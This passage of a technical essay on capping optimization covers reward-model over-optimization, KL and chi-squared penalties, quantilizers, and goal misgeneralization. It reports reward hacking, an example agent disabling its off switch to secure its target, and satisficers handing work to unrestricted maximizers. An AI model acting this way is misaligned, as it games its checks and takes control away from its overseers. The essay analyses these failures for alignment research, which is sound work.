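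A proxy with an upper limit would rule out the problem, and designers can impose that limit by clipping high scores. Kwa and colleagues point out that clipping can create a new flaw, using the example of a stock-trading agent. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so an agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Over-optimization of reward models

Gao and colleagues ran the experiment that most later work starts from. The reward model that stood in for people, called the "gold" model, had 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used nine-tenths of them to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against each proxy and tracked the gold score. It rose and then fell, and two formulas described it well. With d standing for the square root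 of the KL divergence,

best-of-n: gold score = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (α − β·ln d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the penalty weight β. α describes the initial gain and β how quickly it erodes. According to the formulas, best-of-n has lost its whole gain when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak, and reinforcement learning when it reaches about 7.4 times. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, then used it to correctly predict the results for n up to 60,000.

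Regressional failure with normally distributed noise would never make the true value fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to extremal failure, which occurs outside the range of the proxy's training data. Kwa and colleagues similarly conclude from their own measurements that, if the tails are light, errors that depend on the true value probably cause the fall.

Some of the results help decide where to set a cap. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimized more before performance fell, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion. This is mildly reassuring given Arbital's warning that stronger systems find smaller loopholes, but two sizes are weak evidence, and Gao and colleagues say their models were too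 weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

They also calculated the effect of retraining the reward model on fresh labels during optimization. If α and β stayed constant and the distances from each round could be added together, k rounds would raise the final gold score by β·d·ln k. Several short stretches of optimization, each with a new proxy, would then do better than one long stretch.

The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its base, with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty acted like stopping early. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

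Later work has found the same rise and fall in other systems. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments as the true objective. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the shape of the curve is better established than the formula. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for how the curve changes with the amount of preference data. Without that law, developers cannot easily calculate how much pressure another batch of labels would allow.

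*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that the pattern is inevitable for a broad class of run-time selection methods, including best-of-n, when the reward model is flawed. As a remedy, the paper proposes a cap, using an algorithm called HedgeTune to look for the setting at which to stop relying on high scores. It reports that this reduces exploitation of the proxy with little extra computation.

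The evidence on KL penalties in training is less encouraging. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a judge built from Qwen3-14B, with a larger model as the gold standard. Every policy exploited the judge to a similar degree, whether trained with no penalty or with a weight of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' findings. A much heavier penalty must eventually work, since it would hold the policy at its base model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent projects, including GLM-4.5 and Olmo, leave the penalty out.

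### Chi-squared penalties in theory and practice

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared one. They assume only that the proxy has a correlation of r with the true reward under the base policy. Measured in standard deviations, the proxy score is then r times the true reward plus a remainder uncorrelated with it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy can raise the average remainder by at most √((1 − r²)·χ²). Any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward, so

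true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²) )

For a quantilizer that keeps the top fraction q of outputs, χ² is 1/q − 1. Suppose the proxy scores are normally distributed and r is 0.9. Keeping the top 20% then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.59 standard deviations, and keeping the top 10% guarantees at least 0.50. At the top 1% the bound falls to −1.9, so the policy might do much worse than its base. If r is 0.99, keeping the top 1% guarantees a gain of at least 1.27. The bound holds for any distribution of errors, unlike the rule of thumb for power laws.

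Laidlaw and colleagues also changed the penalty to compare occupancy measures, which record how often each policy ends up in each situation. The usual penalty compares the actions that two policies take in the same situation, which can miss small deviations that add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions while the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. Taylor found the same weakness in quantilizers that decide one step at a time.

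They tested the penalties in five environments, training each variant five times. Higher scores are better, and each figure is the median true reward for the penalty weight that did best:

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | Best occupancy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −10.24 |
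| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as on actions |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 |

In every environment, optimizing without a penalty was worse than not optimizing at all. In traffic control, for example, the proxy was average speed, and the policy trained without a penalty blocked the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway could go faster. Both action penalties prevented this collapse in every environment, but in the pandemic and glucose tasks only occupancy penalties brought a real improvement over the base policy. In most of these tasks, the choice between penalizing actions and penalizing occupancy mattered more than the choice between KL and chi-squared.

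For the chatbot, a single answer is the whole episode, so limiting actions is the same as limiting occupancy, and the experiment compares only the divergences. The chi-squared penalty scored 0.13 higher than KL. With five runs each and a standard deviation of 0.27 between the KL runs, this is weak evidence that chi-squared has a higher average, though its runs varied less (a standard deviation of 0.07). The experiment also could not show the main theoretical advantage of chi-squared, because it measured average reward, and an output that appears once in a million answers would almost never turn up.

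The KL penalty looks more useful in Laidlaw and colleagues' results than in Gao and colleagues', but the two results are compatible. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalty with training that continued until the true reward collapsed. Gao and colleagues compared policies at the same distance from the base and found that the penalty did not improve on stopping early. In both cases, limiting the pressure helped. But Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty weight that did best on the true reward, and designers who cannot measure that reward could not choose the weight this way. Laidlaw and colleagues also report that chi-squared and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of weights, which would make it safer to choose a weight without measuring the true reward.

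### When the base is a learned imitator

All of these caps measure distance from a base, so a poor base can make even a strict cap useless or harmful. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies training in which an automatic checker accepts or rejects each answer, and some accepted answers exploit the checker instead of being correct. A KL penalty pulls the model towards the base model's mix of correct answers and exploits. In one setting, training without a strong penalty made exploits rarer than in that mix. Raising the penalty weight to 0.3 removed this benefit and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. In other settings, training made exploits more common, so a pull towards the base could help.

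For safety, designers usually want the system to stay close to what trustworthy people would do. They can't write down the probabilities of human actions, so they use a model trained to predict those actions. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a system can stay close to such a model without staying close to what those people would do.

Suppose human traders never place fake orders, but the imitator is uncertain about this and gives fake orders a probability of 1%. The imitator still predicts the humans very well, with a KL divergence of only 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from it, yet places fake orders in 1% of its decisions and has infinite KL divergence from the humans. A quantilizer has the same problem, because its guarantee only limits its rate of fake orders to 1/q times the imitator's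 rate. With q = 0.01, it could place them every time.

More data would correct this mistake, but Cohen and colleagues argue that data can never cover every situation. They study an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people act and gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. For any hypothesis that fits the data, there is another that predicts the same behavior until some simple event that has never happened, such as a stock index passing a round number, and pure reward-seeking afterwards. Both fit the data equally well. If the second hypothesis's program is 20 bits longer, the imitator must give it at least about a millionth of the first's weight.

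An agent can exploit this by waiting for the event and then maximizing its reward. The switch uses at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats, over the agent's entire life. This bound doesn't depend on how long the agent continues afterwards or how well the humans behaved. More training data helps only by using up simple events, and Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

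No real imitator works like this ideal one, so the researchers tested the idea on the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in a conversation and earned reward when a small sentiment model judged the student's replies to be positive. Mixtral wrote the student's replies and served as the agent's base model. An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune because it no longer restrained the agent once the agent found a strategy that earned high reward, and a penalty heavy enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. The researchers therefore built the agent so that its total KL divergence over a conversation could not exceed a fixed budget.

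With a budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment model scored its empty replies as neutral, which earned half of the maximum reward. The agent used most of its budget in the first few replies, because Mixtral itself predicts more silence once a conversation has gone silent. With 10 nats, the agent achieved this only part of the time. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations, it preferred the original Mixtral teacher to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

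A budget of 10 nats allows behavior that the base shows about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence, so the agent's behavior had probably moved further from real people's than from the base model's. A density-ratio cap of the same size would not have prevented this. If an agent can fall silent every time within 20 nats, then silence has a base probability of at least e⁻²⁰, and a quantilizer with q = e⁻²⁰ could also choose it every time. Only a much tighter cap or a better base would help prevent it.

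Empty replies were at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total KL budget, even though the average KL divergence per token was lower. Developers who monitor KL divergence per token could therefore miss a permanent change in behavior that used up KL budget only at the start. The experiment shows an agent using a modest KL budget to push an imitator into behavior that its human examples would rarely contain. It does not confirm the whole theory, because silence is a simple behavior for reasons unrelated to the reward.

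Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base, a pessimistic imitator that keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. With high probability, this never exceeds the true probability that a human would take the action, so limiting distance from the imitator also limits distance from humans. A density-ratio cap would regain its guarantee in the same way. The lowest probabilities add up to less than one, and the system uses the remaining probability to ask a person for help. These requests become rare over time, but they are most likely in new situations, where people may find it hardest to answer. Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to build such an imitator. They suggest approximating it with several models, but hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe could occur, because all of the models might overlook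 the same possibility.

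## Whether a mildly optimizing system stays mild

Taylor's guarantee covers a single choice, but a working agent makes thousands, and some of them set other machines to work. Capping each choice therefore may not cap what the agent eventually brings about.

### Mild steps that add up

Suppose human traders place a large bet on falling prices on one day in ten. On one in a hundred of those days, they also dump shares to push prices down, so the combination happens on one day in a thousand. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that makes the two choices separately could place the bet every day and dump shares on one day in ten. Each step stays within its tenfold limit, but the combination becomes a hundred times as common.

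Over n successive choices, the density ratio of the whole sequence can reach (1/q)ⁿ. With q = 0.1 and ten steps, the ratio can reach ten billion, so a plan that humans would carry out once in ten billion attempts could become the agent's normal behavior.

This compounding does damage only when harm depends on how the steps combine. If the harm from each step doesn't depend on the other steps, each step's expected harm is at most 1/q times its base level, and the total expected harm is at most 1/q times the base total, however many steps there are. Small trades in unrelated shares nearly meet this condition, but building up one large position does not.

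Designers could make each step milder. Keeping about the top 79% at every step holds the ratio over ten steps to ten. They could also rank complete plans and keep the top 10% of those, which is how Carey applied quantilizing to tasks with many steps. The table compares these rules for ten independent steps with normally distributed proxy scores, where the unit is one standard deviation of a single step's score:

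| Selection rule | Largest density ratio over ten steps | Average gain in total proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% at each step | 10 billion | 17.5 |
| Top 79% at each step | 10 | 3.6 |
| Top 10% of complete plans | 10 | 5.5 |

Ranking complete plans makes better use of the same limit, but its gain is less than a third of the gain from unrestricted compounding. The gap grows with the length of the task, because the gain from ranking complete plans rises only with the square root of the number of steps.

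It may also be impractical. The members of SatisfIA, Jobst Heitzig's research project on AI agents that do not maximize, point out that the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Any method that scans a large share of them soon becomes unworkable. Sampling avoids the scan when q is large, but if q is one in a billion, the system would have to draw and score at least a billion complete plans.

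In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Gillen proposes building a plan one action at a time while keeping the limit on the whole plan. The planner starts with the distribution it wants over complete plans and draws the first action from it. It then draws each later action from the same distribution, conditioned on the actions already chosen. In the example above, a planner that had already placed the bet would dump shares only as often as humans do, because placing the bet every day uses up the whole tenfold allowance.

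A reader objected that this may only restate the problem, since it needs an exact way to split the distribution into steps, and such splits are rare. Gillen replied that approximate splits should be easy to find. He hoped to prove that some of them barely change q, but he had not started the proof. Small errors could compound over many steps. If each step makes an action 5% too likely, a plan of 100 such steps ends up 131 times too likely.

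His fallback is rejection sampling, in which the system generates complete plans with the approximate method and discards some so that the rest appear at the correct rates. This is possible because the correct probability of any surviving plan is its base probability divided by q. If the error can reach a factor of 131, the system would generate about 131 plans for each one it kept. That is practical as long as the designers know how large the error can get and the system can score a complete plan before acting on it.

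Another extension of quantilizing assigns the hidden harm to the states an agent passes through. If the harm adds up over time, designers need to limit only how much more often the agent visits each state than the base does, much as Laidlaw and colleagues did with occupancy measures. In a fully known environment with finitely many states, a polynomial-time algorithm finds the best policy of this kind, so this is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. But the state has to record whatever makes a combination harmful, such as the size of the current bet. If harm can depend on the entire history, the state has to include it, and the number of states again grows exponentially.

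Compounding is therefore a serious flaw in capping each step separately. Designers can instead cap the whole sequence of steps, if they accept a smaller gain and can predict where a plan leads.

### Handing the work to a maximizer

An agent can keep to its cap and still get an uncapped system to do the work. A satisficer is especially prone to this because it accepts any plan whose expected result reaches a threshold. On Arbital, Yudkowsky calls satisficing reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, because a satisficer would be content to build another satisficer but may be just as content to build a maximizer.

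Stuart Armstrong argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that becoming a maximizer will often be an easier way for a satisficer to meet its threshold. Whatever the goal, a maximizer's expected performance is at least as good as a satisficer's. If a complicated strategy would meet the threshold, so would becoming a maximizer that then chooses its own strategy. For a system that can rewrite itself, this may take less work than carrying out the complicated strategy.

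A reader gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its threshold only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. The satisficer wants an expected nine paperclips and enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If it loses the toss, it gets eight paperclips. If it wins, the host offers nine, and then ten if it turns down the nine. The satisficer knows it will accept nine, so its expected prize is 8.5, below its threshold. A maximizer would hold out for ten and expect nine, so the satisficer has to become one before the toss.

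Another reader pointed out that a satisficer that picks a complete strategy in advance doesn't need to rewrite itself, because it can plan to turn down the nine. Armstrong took this as support for his claim, since such a satisficer would behave like a maximizer anyway. But the support is limited, because when several strategies clear the threshold, the satisficer can still choose among them by its original rule.

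One critic thought Armstrong had specified the satisficer badly by giving it a maximizer's goal and then telling it to stop early. The critic suggested a goal that is met only when the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, which would give the agent a reason not to become a paperclip maximizer, since a maximizer would overshoot. Armstrong answered that this is a maximizer with a bounded goal, and the two agreed that their disagreement was mostly about terminology. The range rules out a helper that makes as many paperclips as it can, but not one that goes to extremes to keep the number at ten.

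Outside cases like the game show, Armstrong's argument doesn't establish everything his title claims. It shows that a satisficer would find a maximizer acceptable, not that it would prefer one. But the definition of satisficing doesn't specify how an agent chooses among acceptable plans, so the agent could still choose a maximizer. That is a good reason not to rely on a threshold alone.

Preventing the agent from changing its own code would not be enough either, because it could build a separate system. One of Armstrong's readers thought the usual danger was that a satisficer would build a maximizing helper to gather resources, and that the helper would keep going after the satisficer had met its goal.

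A quantilizer is better protected, because the density ratio limits how often it can choose to build a maximizer. Suppose human traders hand the firm's money to an unrestricted trading program once in a million decisions. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer does so at most once in ten thousand. But a single handover may be enough to end the system's mildness, and over ten thousand decisions the chance of at least one is up to 63%, compared with 1% for the human traders. The protection also depends on how often people in the base build or call powerful optimizers, which could be routine if the agent imitates software engineers.

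Yudkowsky wants the measure of optimization to include whatever the agent builds. Building a system as mild as the agent could count as mild, but building a strong optimizer should not, even if it takes little effort. But the agent would need a way to measure a system's optimizing power before the system exists. Gillen also grants that a quantilizer might create a maximizer as its successor. His "best guess" for preventing this is to penalize plans that gain much more power than a quantilizer normally would, using a measure that Turner developed.

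### A quantilizer as an optimizer with few bits

A more radical criticism is that quantilizing amounts to restricting an optimizer's output. According to one critic, a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ performs about as well as a perfect optimizer that can choose only among strategies n bits long. That is 6.6 bits for q = 0.01 and 20 bits for q = one in a million. MIRI researchers had already considered controlling a powerful AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and were not satisfied with the idea, so the critic considers quantilizers a failure too.

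If the base distribution favors short descriptions, the best strategy that n bits can describe has a base probability of at least about 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾, where c is a constant that depends on how the bits encode strategies. Every strategy in the top 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾ of the ranking must then score at least as well, so a quantilizer that keeps this fraction does at least as well as the restricted optimizer.

The argument in the other direction uses a pseudorandom generator, a short program that produces a long list of strategies as if it were sampling the base. About one strategy in 2ⁿ belongs to the top 2⁻ⁿ, so one should appear if the list is a small multiple of 2ⁿ entries long. Stating its position takes about n bits, and the instruction to generate the list and carry out that entry adds a constant number of bits. An optimizer with slightly more than n bits can therefore find a strategy from the same top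 fraction that the quantilizer samples.

For the values of q that designers usually discuss, the constant c matters more than n. If c were 50 bits, matching an optimizer with seven bits would require a q of about one in 10¹⁷. The equivalence is therefore almost uninformative about a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

It also compares proxy scores rather than harm, and it requires a base distribution that favors strategies with short descriptions, which human behavior does not. "Write a program that maximizes profit and give it the firm's money" is a short instruction that traders almost never follow. An optimizer limited to short strategies could follow it every time, while a quantilizer based on human traders would rarely do so.

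The argument is much stronger if designers use random programs as the base. Twenty bits can pick out any program from a list of a million, however powerful it is. A cap measured in bits limits how much information selection adds, so a system can stay within it by making one well-chosen call to something powerful. This is the delegation problem again, and the protection must again come from a base in which such calls are rare.

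### Bounded goals and resistance to interference

A modest goal can also bring an agent into conflict with people. Suppose the trading agent has to earn a million dollars this year and accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. Honest trading would succeed 98% of the time if nobody intervened, but there is a 5% chance that the owners will switch the agent off first, which lowers the overall chance to about 93%. The agent therefore rejects honest trading alone, but accepts disabling the off switch and then trading honestly, which has a 98% chance. Lowering the threshold to 90% would make honest trading alone acceptable, but the agent could still choose to disable the switch.

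A reader of SatisfIA's work objected that an agent that wants only a few trillion paperclips could still end up in a deadly conflict with humanity, because people who knew its goal would shut it down, and its surest way to finish would be to take away their ability to interfere. The reader concluded that the problem is conflicting goals, not maximization, so they thought quantilizing was a dead end.

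SatisfIA's designs go further than satisficing by giving the agent an aspiration, which is an exact target for the expected total of some quantity. The target is exact because an agent that only has to reach "at least" a certain amount is still free to maximize. In each situation, the agent calculates the highest and lowest totals it could expect to reach, and any target between them is achievable.

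SatisfIA's algorithm looks for moderate actions that hit the target on average. It takes one action expected to give no more than the target and one expected to give no less, then picks between them at random, with odds that make the average equal the target. After each step it sets a new target that fits the new situation. Choosing at random between the policies with the highest and lowest totals could also hit the target on average, but it would be disastrous. In the project's example, an agent told to restore the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level might choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect.

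In another of the project's examples, an agent shops for apples at a market that sells one or two packs of three. Walking always gets it there, while public transport gets it there two times in three and otherwise brings it home with nothing. Its target is an average of three apples. If it walks, it buys one pack. If it takes public transport, it can expect between two and four apples overall, depending on what it buys, and three is halfway between. When it reaches the market, it therefore aims halfway between three and six apples by tossing a fair coin to choose between one pack and two. This gives an average of 4.5 apples when it reaches the market, and since it gets there only two-thirds of the time, an overall average of three.

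Many policies usually meet such a target, and the project wants to use this freedom to pick a safe one. Possible criteria include how much the agent changes its surroundings and how much power it holds at each step. In reply to the reader, a member of the project agreed that conflicting goals are a separate and severe problem, and said that aspirations alone would not make an AI safe. The member added that an AI's goals come from tasks people give it, so it should refuse tasks that interfere with what other people want, such as making a trillion paperclips. For the most powerful systems, a human jury might have to approve each plan.

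This reply largely concedes the point. A refusal rule or a jury could prevent the conflict, but the modest target does not.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) makes a more general case against relying on restraint. It considers a game of Pac-Man with three possible endings: a ghost catches the player, the player survives and eats a cherry, or the player survives and eats an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways. Death has the highest value in two of them and a fruit in the other four, so a maximizer survives in two-thirds of the cases, because two of the three endings require survival.

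Turner and Tadepalli's theorem generalizes this count. They call a decision rule retargetable if swapping the values of outcomes can redirect it, for example from death to survival. If every assignment of values that leads to death has n distinct rearrangements that lead to survival, then assignments favoring survival outnumber the others by at least n to one. They show that any rule that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes is retargetable. Turner's post *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power* lists satisficers among the designs covered, along with quantilizers whose base distribution makes all plans equally likely.

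In the Pac-Man example, a cap does not change how often the agent dies on average. A quantilizer that picks at random from the best two endings dies half the time in the four orders where death is one of them, and never in the other two. Averaged over all six orders, it dies one time in three, as often as the maximizer. Turner concludes that, for agents that decide by expected utility, alignment is hard because they are so easy to direct at the wrong goal, not because they maximize too hard. If he is right, a cap on selection does not address that difficulty.

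This result for quantilizers depends on the equal base, however. If human traders disable an off switch only once in a million decisions, a quantilizer based on them with q = 0.01 would still rarely do so, however its goals were rearranged. The theorem also counts possible goals without estimating which ones designers would give an AI. "Power" in the theorem means access to many outcomes, which need not harm anyone. Turner and Tadepalli say they have not proved that people will build AI that seeks power over the world. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how far such theorems bear on existential risk from AI.

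The tendency that Turner describes also depends on capability. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the first room contains a key and a sword lies several rooms away. An agent that values the key more might stay in the first room. Swapping the two values would send it out for the sword, but only if it had explored that far in training. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never leaves the first room, whatever the rewards are. A cap on capability would therefore weaken the tendency, even where a cap on selection would not.

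The SatisfIA member doubted that Turner's claim extends to every scheme based on expected utility, and thought the counting argument assumed a random choice among acceptable policies. The project's agents do not choose that way. The theorem would probably apply to an agent that picked at random among all policies that met its target. It does not cover a rule that also measures the agent's power and avoids plans that increase it, because such a rule depends on more than the utility of outcomes.

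Most of the protection therefore has to come from the safety criteria, which are proxies too. Yudkowsky warns that an AI trying as hard as possible to minimize its impact could develop its own pathologies, and the same could happen with a measure of power. SatisfIA also assumes that programmers write the decision algorithm by hand rather than letting it emerge from training, which rules out building the agent as a single large neural network.

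## The objection from objectives learned inside the system

SatisfIA's programmers can write a limit into its decision algorithm, but developers of a large neural network cannot, because training determines how the network makes decisions. If training gives the network an objective of its own, limiting how hard the developers optimize their proxy may not limit how hard the network pursues that objective.

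### How training can produce a second objective

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it searches internally for outputs or plans that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. An image classifier usually isn't one either. Training selected it for accuracy, but it doesn't search when it labels a photograph. However, a network could learn to run a planning algorithm, and then both the network and the training algorithm that produced it would be optimizers.

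The training algorithm chooses the network's parameters θ by the behavior they lead to. If the network in turn picks the policy π that is best by its own objective, the two searches fit together like this:

θ* = argmax_θ E[ O_training(π_θ) ], where π_θ = argmax_π E[ O_learned(π | θ) ]

Here argmax means the choice with the highest value. Training compares only the policies π_θ, so it does not rule out any learned objective that produces high-scoring behavior in the training situations. After training, the network acts on the learned objective, and the training objective has no further influence.

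Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door in its training mazes is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward. They behave differently only in a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red.

Hubinger and colleagues expect learned objectives to be proxies quite often, partly because proxies take less computation to pursue. In their analogy, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but people care about things like food and community, and some decide not to have children. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly reduces its chance of reproducing twenty years later, a calculation that a child who dislikes pain can skip. Wrong objectives also tend to outnumber right ones, since many different objectives can fit the same training data.

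### What a cap on training leaves in place

Training can spend its effort on tuning habits for particular situations or on building a search process that works in all of them. Hubinger and colleagues compare the two in a toy model. An agent faces N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training supplies P bits of optimization, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Building a search process that contributes x bits in every situation uses f(x) of the training bits, and training spreads the remainder over the N situations. Each situation then gets a total of

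(P − f(x))/N + x

When N is large, the first term is small, so building a network that searches is worthwhile. Hubinger and colleagues give the examples of chess and Go, where the best programs at the time searched through possible moves during play because tuned heuristics alone could not cover enough positions.

They do not draw a conclusion about caps from this model, but one follows from it. At the best value of x, one more bit of internal search costs N bits of training, which is also the cost of one more bit of tuned habits in every situation. P does not enter into that comparison. A developer who shortens training therefore cuts the tuned habits first and the internal search last. The following figures assume, purely for illustration, that f(x) = x² and N = 100:

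| Training, in bits | Internal search per situation | Tuned habits per situation | Share from internal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 75 | 40% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 25 | 67% |
| 2,500 | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| 1,600 | 40 | 0 | 100% |

Cutting the training from 10,000 bits to 5,000 makes the agent less capable overall, but the agent still searches as hard as before. Only a very severe cap on training makes it search less hard.

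Hubinger and colleagues say that the model makes many questionable assumptions, and real training may not divide its effort as efficiently as the model does. Training improves a network in small steps, and a search process may be useless until most of its parts are in place. If so, stopping early could prevent the search process from forming.

A cap could also end training while a learned optimizer is still pursuing a proxy. A robot that cares about clean floors has to understand how sweeping cleans them, but a robot that cares about sweeping does not. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest that learned optimizers might first become good at pursuing proxies and only later, if ever, pursue the training objective itself.

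Developers could instead apply the cap to the internal search, for example by penalizing the time a network takes to compute its output. This favors ready-made heuristics over search. But Hubinger and colleagues argue that the penalty can also encourage the wrong objective, because a network that searches anyway can save time by optimizing a simple proxy. They also suggest training many narrow systems instead of one general system, since search has less of an advantage on narrow tasks.

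A cap on overall capability has a different weakness. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a robot whose objective is to minimize the amount of stuff that exists. It cleans well because it wrongly believes that the dirt it cleans up is destroyed. A cap that kept the robot ignorant would keep it useful, but the good behavior would end as soon as the robot learned where the dirt goes.

### What a quantilizer inherits from its base model

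Limiting selection among outputs has even less effect on internal search, because the network searches before it produces an output. A capped selection rule can choose among options generated by an uncapped search, much as a capped agent can delegate to a maximizer.

A quantilizer that uses a trained network as its base therefore inherits the network's tendencies. Suppose the designers train a trading model with a reward that correctly counts every harm as well as profit. One fund rises in every year of the training data, and the model learns to hold as much of it as it can. Then the fund starts to collapse, and 99% of the plans the model generates would buy more of it. If the quantilizer ranks plans with a scoring model trained on the same years, those plans will probably rank highly, and changing q will make little difference.

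Taylor's guarantee still holds, but only relative to the base model's harm, which the designers estimated to be close to zero while the fund was rising. Now the model's typical plan is harmful, so even q = 1 offers no protection.

If the score were correct, the quantilizer would choose a good plan in one decision out of ten with q = 0.1 and in every decision with q = 0.01. Stronger selection would make this system safer, because the fault lies in the model that proposes the plans and the score corrects for it.

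### A correct reward and a wrong goal

Researchers have produced this kind of failure in CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The levels varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then moved the coin to random places and tested the agents without further training. The agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

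This is the clearest counterexample to the proxy-only view. The designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this failure from a misspecified reward, where a system behaves in an unintended way and still scores highly. Their agents scored poorly on the reward used in training, so the failure could not have come from optimizing that reward too well.

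The agents improved greatly when the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, and more random placement helped further. The ordinary variety of the levels had not been enough because the coin was always at the right-hand end. Even agents trained without random placement missed the coin somewhat less often than they would have if it had been invisible, so they had not learned to ignore it completely.

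The researchers also made the end wall permeable to find out what the agent was pursuing. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right. It had apparently learned to move right rather than to reach the wall where the coin used to be.

The critic, which estimates future reward during training, had learned to give the highest values to positions at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. A designer who used this critic to choose among the agent's possible moves would have favored the wall over the coin, however strong or weak the selection was. The scoring model in the trading example could fail in the same way.

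In another of their experiments, the agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in its training had determined whether the goal was the color or the shape. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general problem as feedback that is underspecified but not incorrect.

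Shah and colleagues found the same failure in other kinds of system. One agent earned rewards for visiting colored spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert bot. When the researchers substituted a bot that visited the spheres in a bad order, the agent followed that bot and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It kept following even though it could observe the penalties it was collecting.

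They also gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of arithmetic expressions, each with exactly two unknown values that the model had to ask for. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" The experiment involved no reinforcement learning, so nobody was optimizing the model for a high score on this task.

It is often harder to tell which failure has occurred. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may have seen few harmful questions in training and learned to be informative in every case. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred such answers. If they did, the reward itself was wrong.

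These experiments show that a correct reward can produce a wrong goal, but they don't measure how often this happens. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to show the effect. The experiments also don't establish that the agents were learned optimizers. Langosco and colleagues say they did not demonstrate internal search, and an agent can learn to run to the right without it. The case against the proxy-only view doesn't depend on whether the agents were optimizers, because either kind of agent can competently pursue the wrong goal.

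### Goodhart's law one level down

Someone who holds the proxy-only view can answer that the flawed proxy has moved inside the system. For the CoinRun agent, moving right was a proxy for getting the coin, and it stopped working in new levels. Hubinger and colleagues themselves call one form of the problem "proxy alignment." They describe a cleaning robot whose objective is to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans floors as long as that is the easiest way to get dust, but later it vacuums up the soil from a potted plant.

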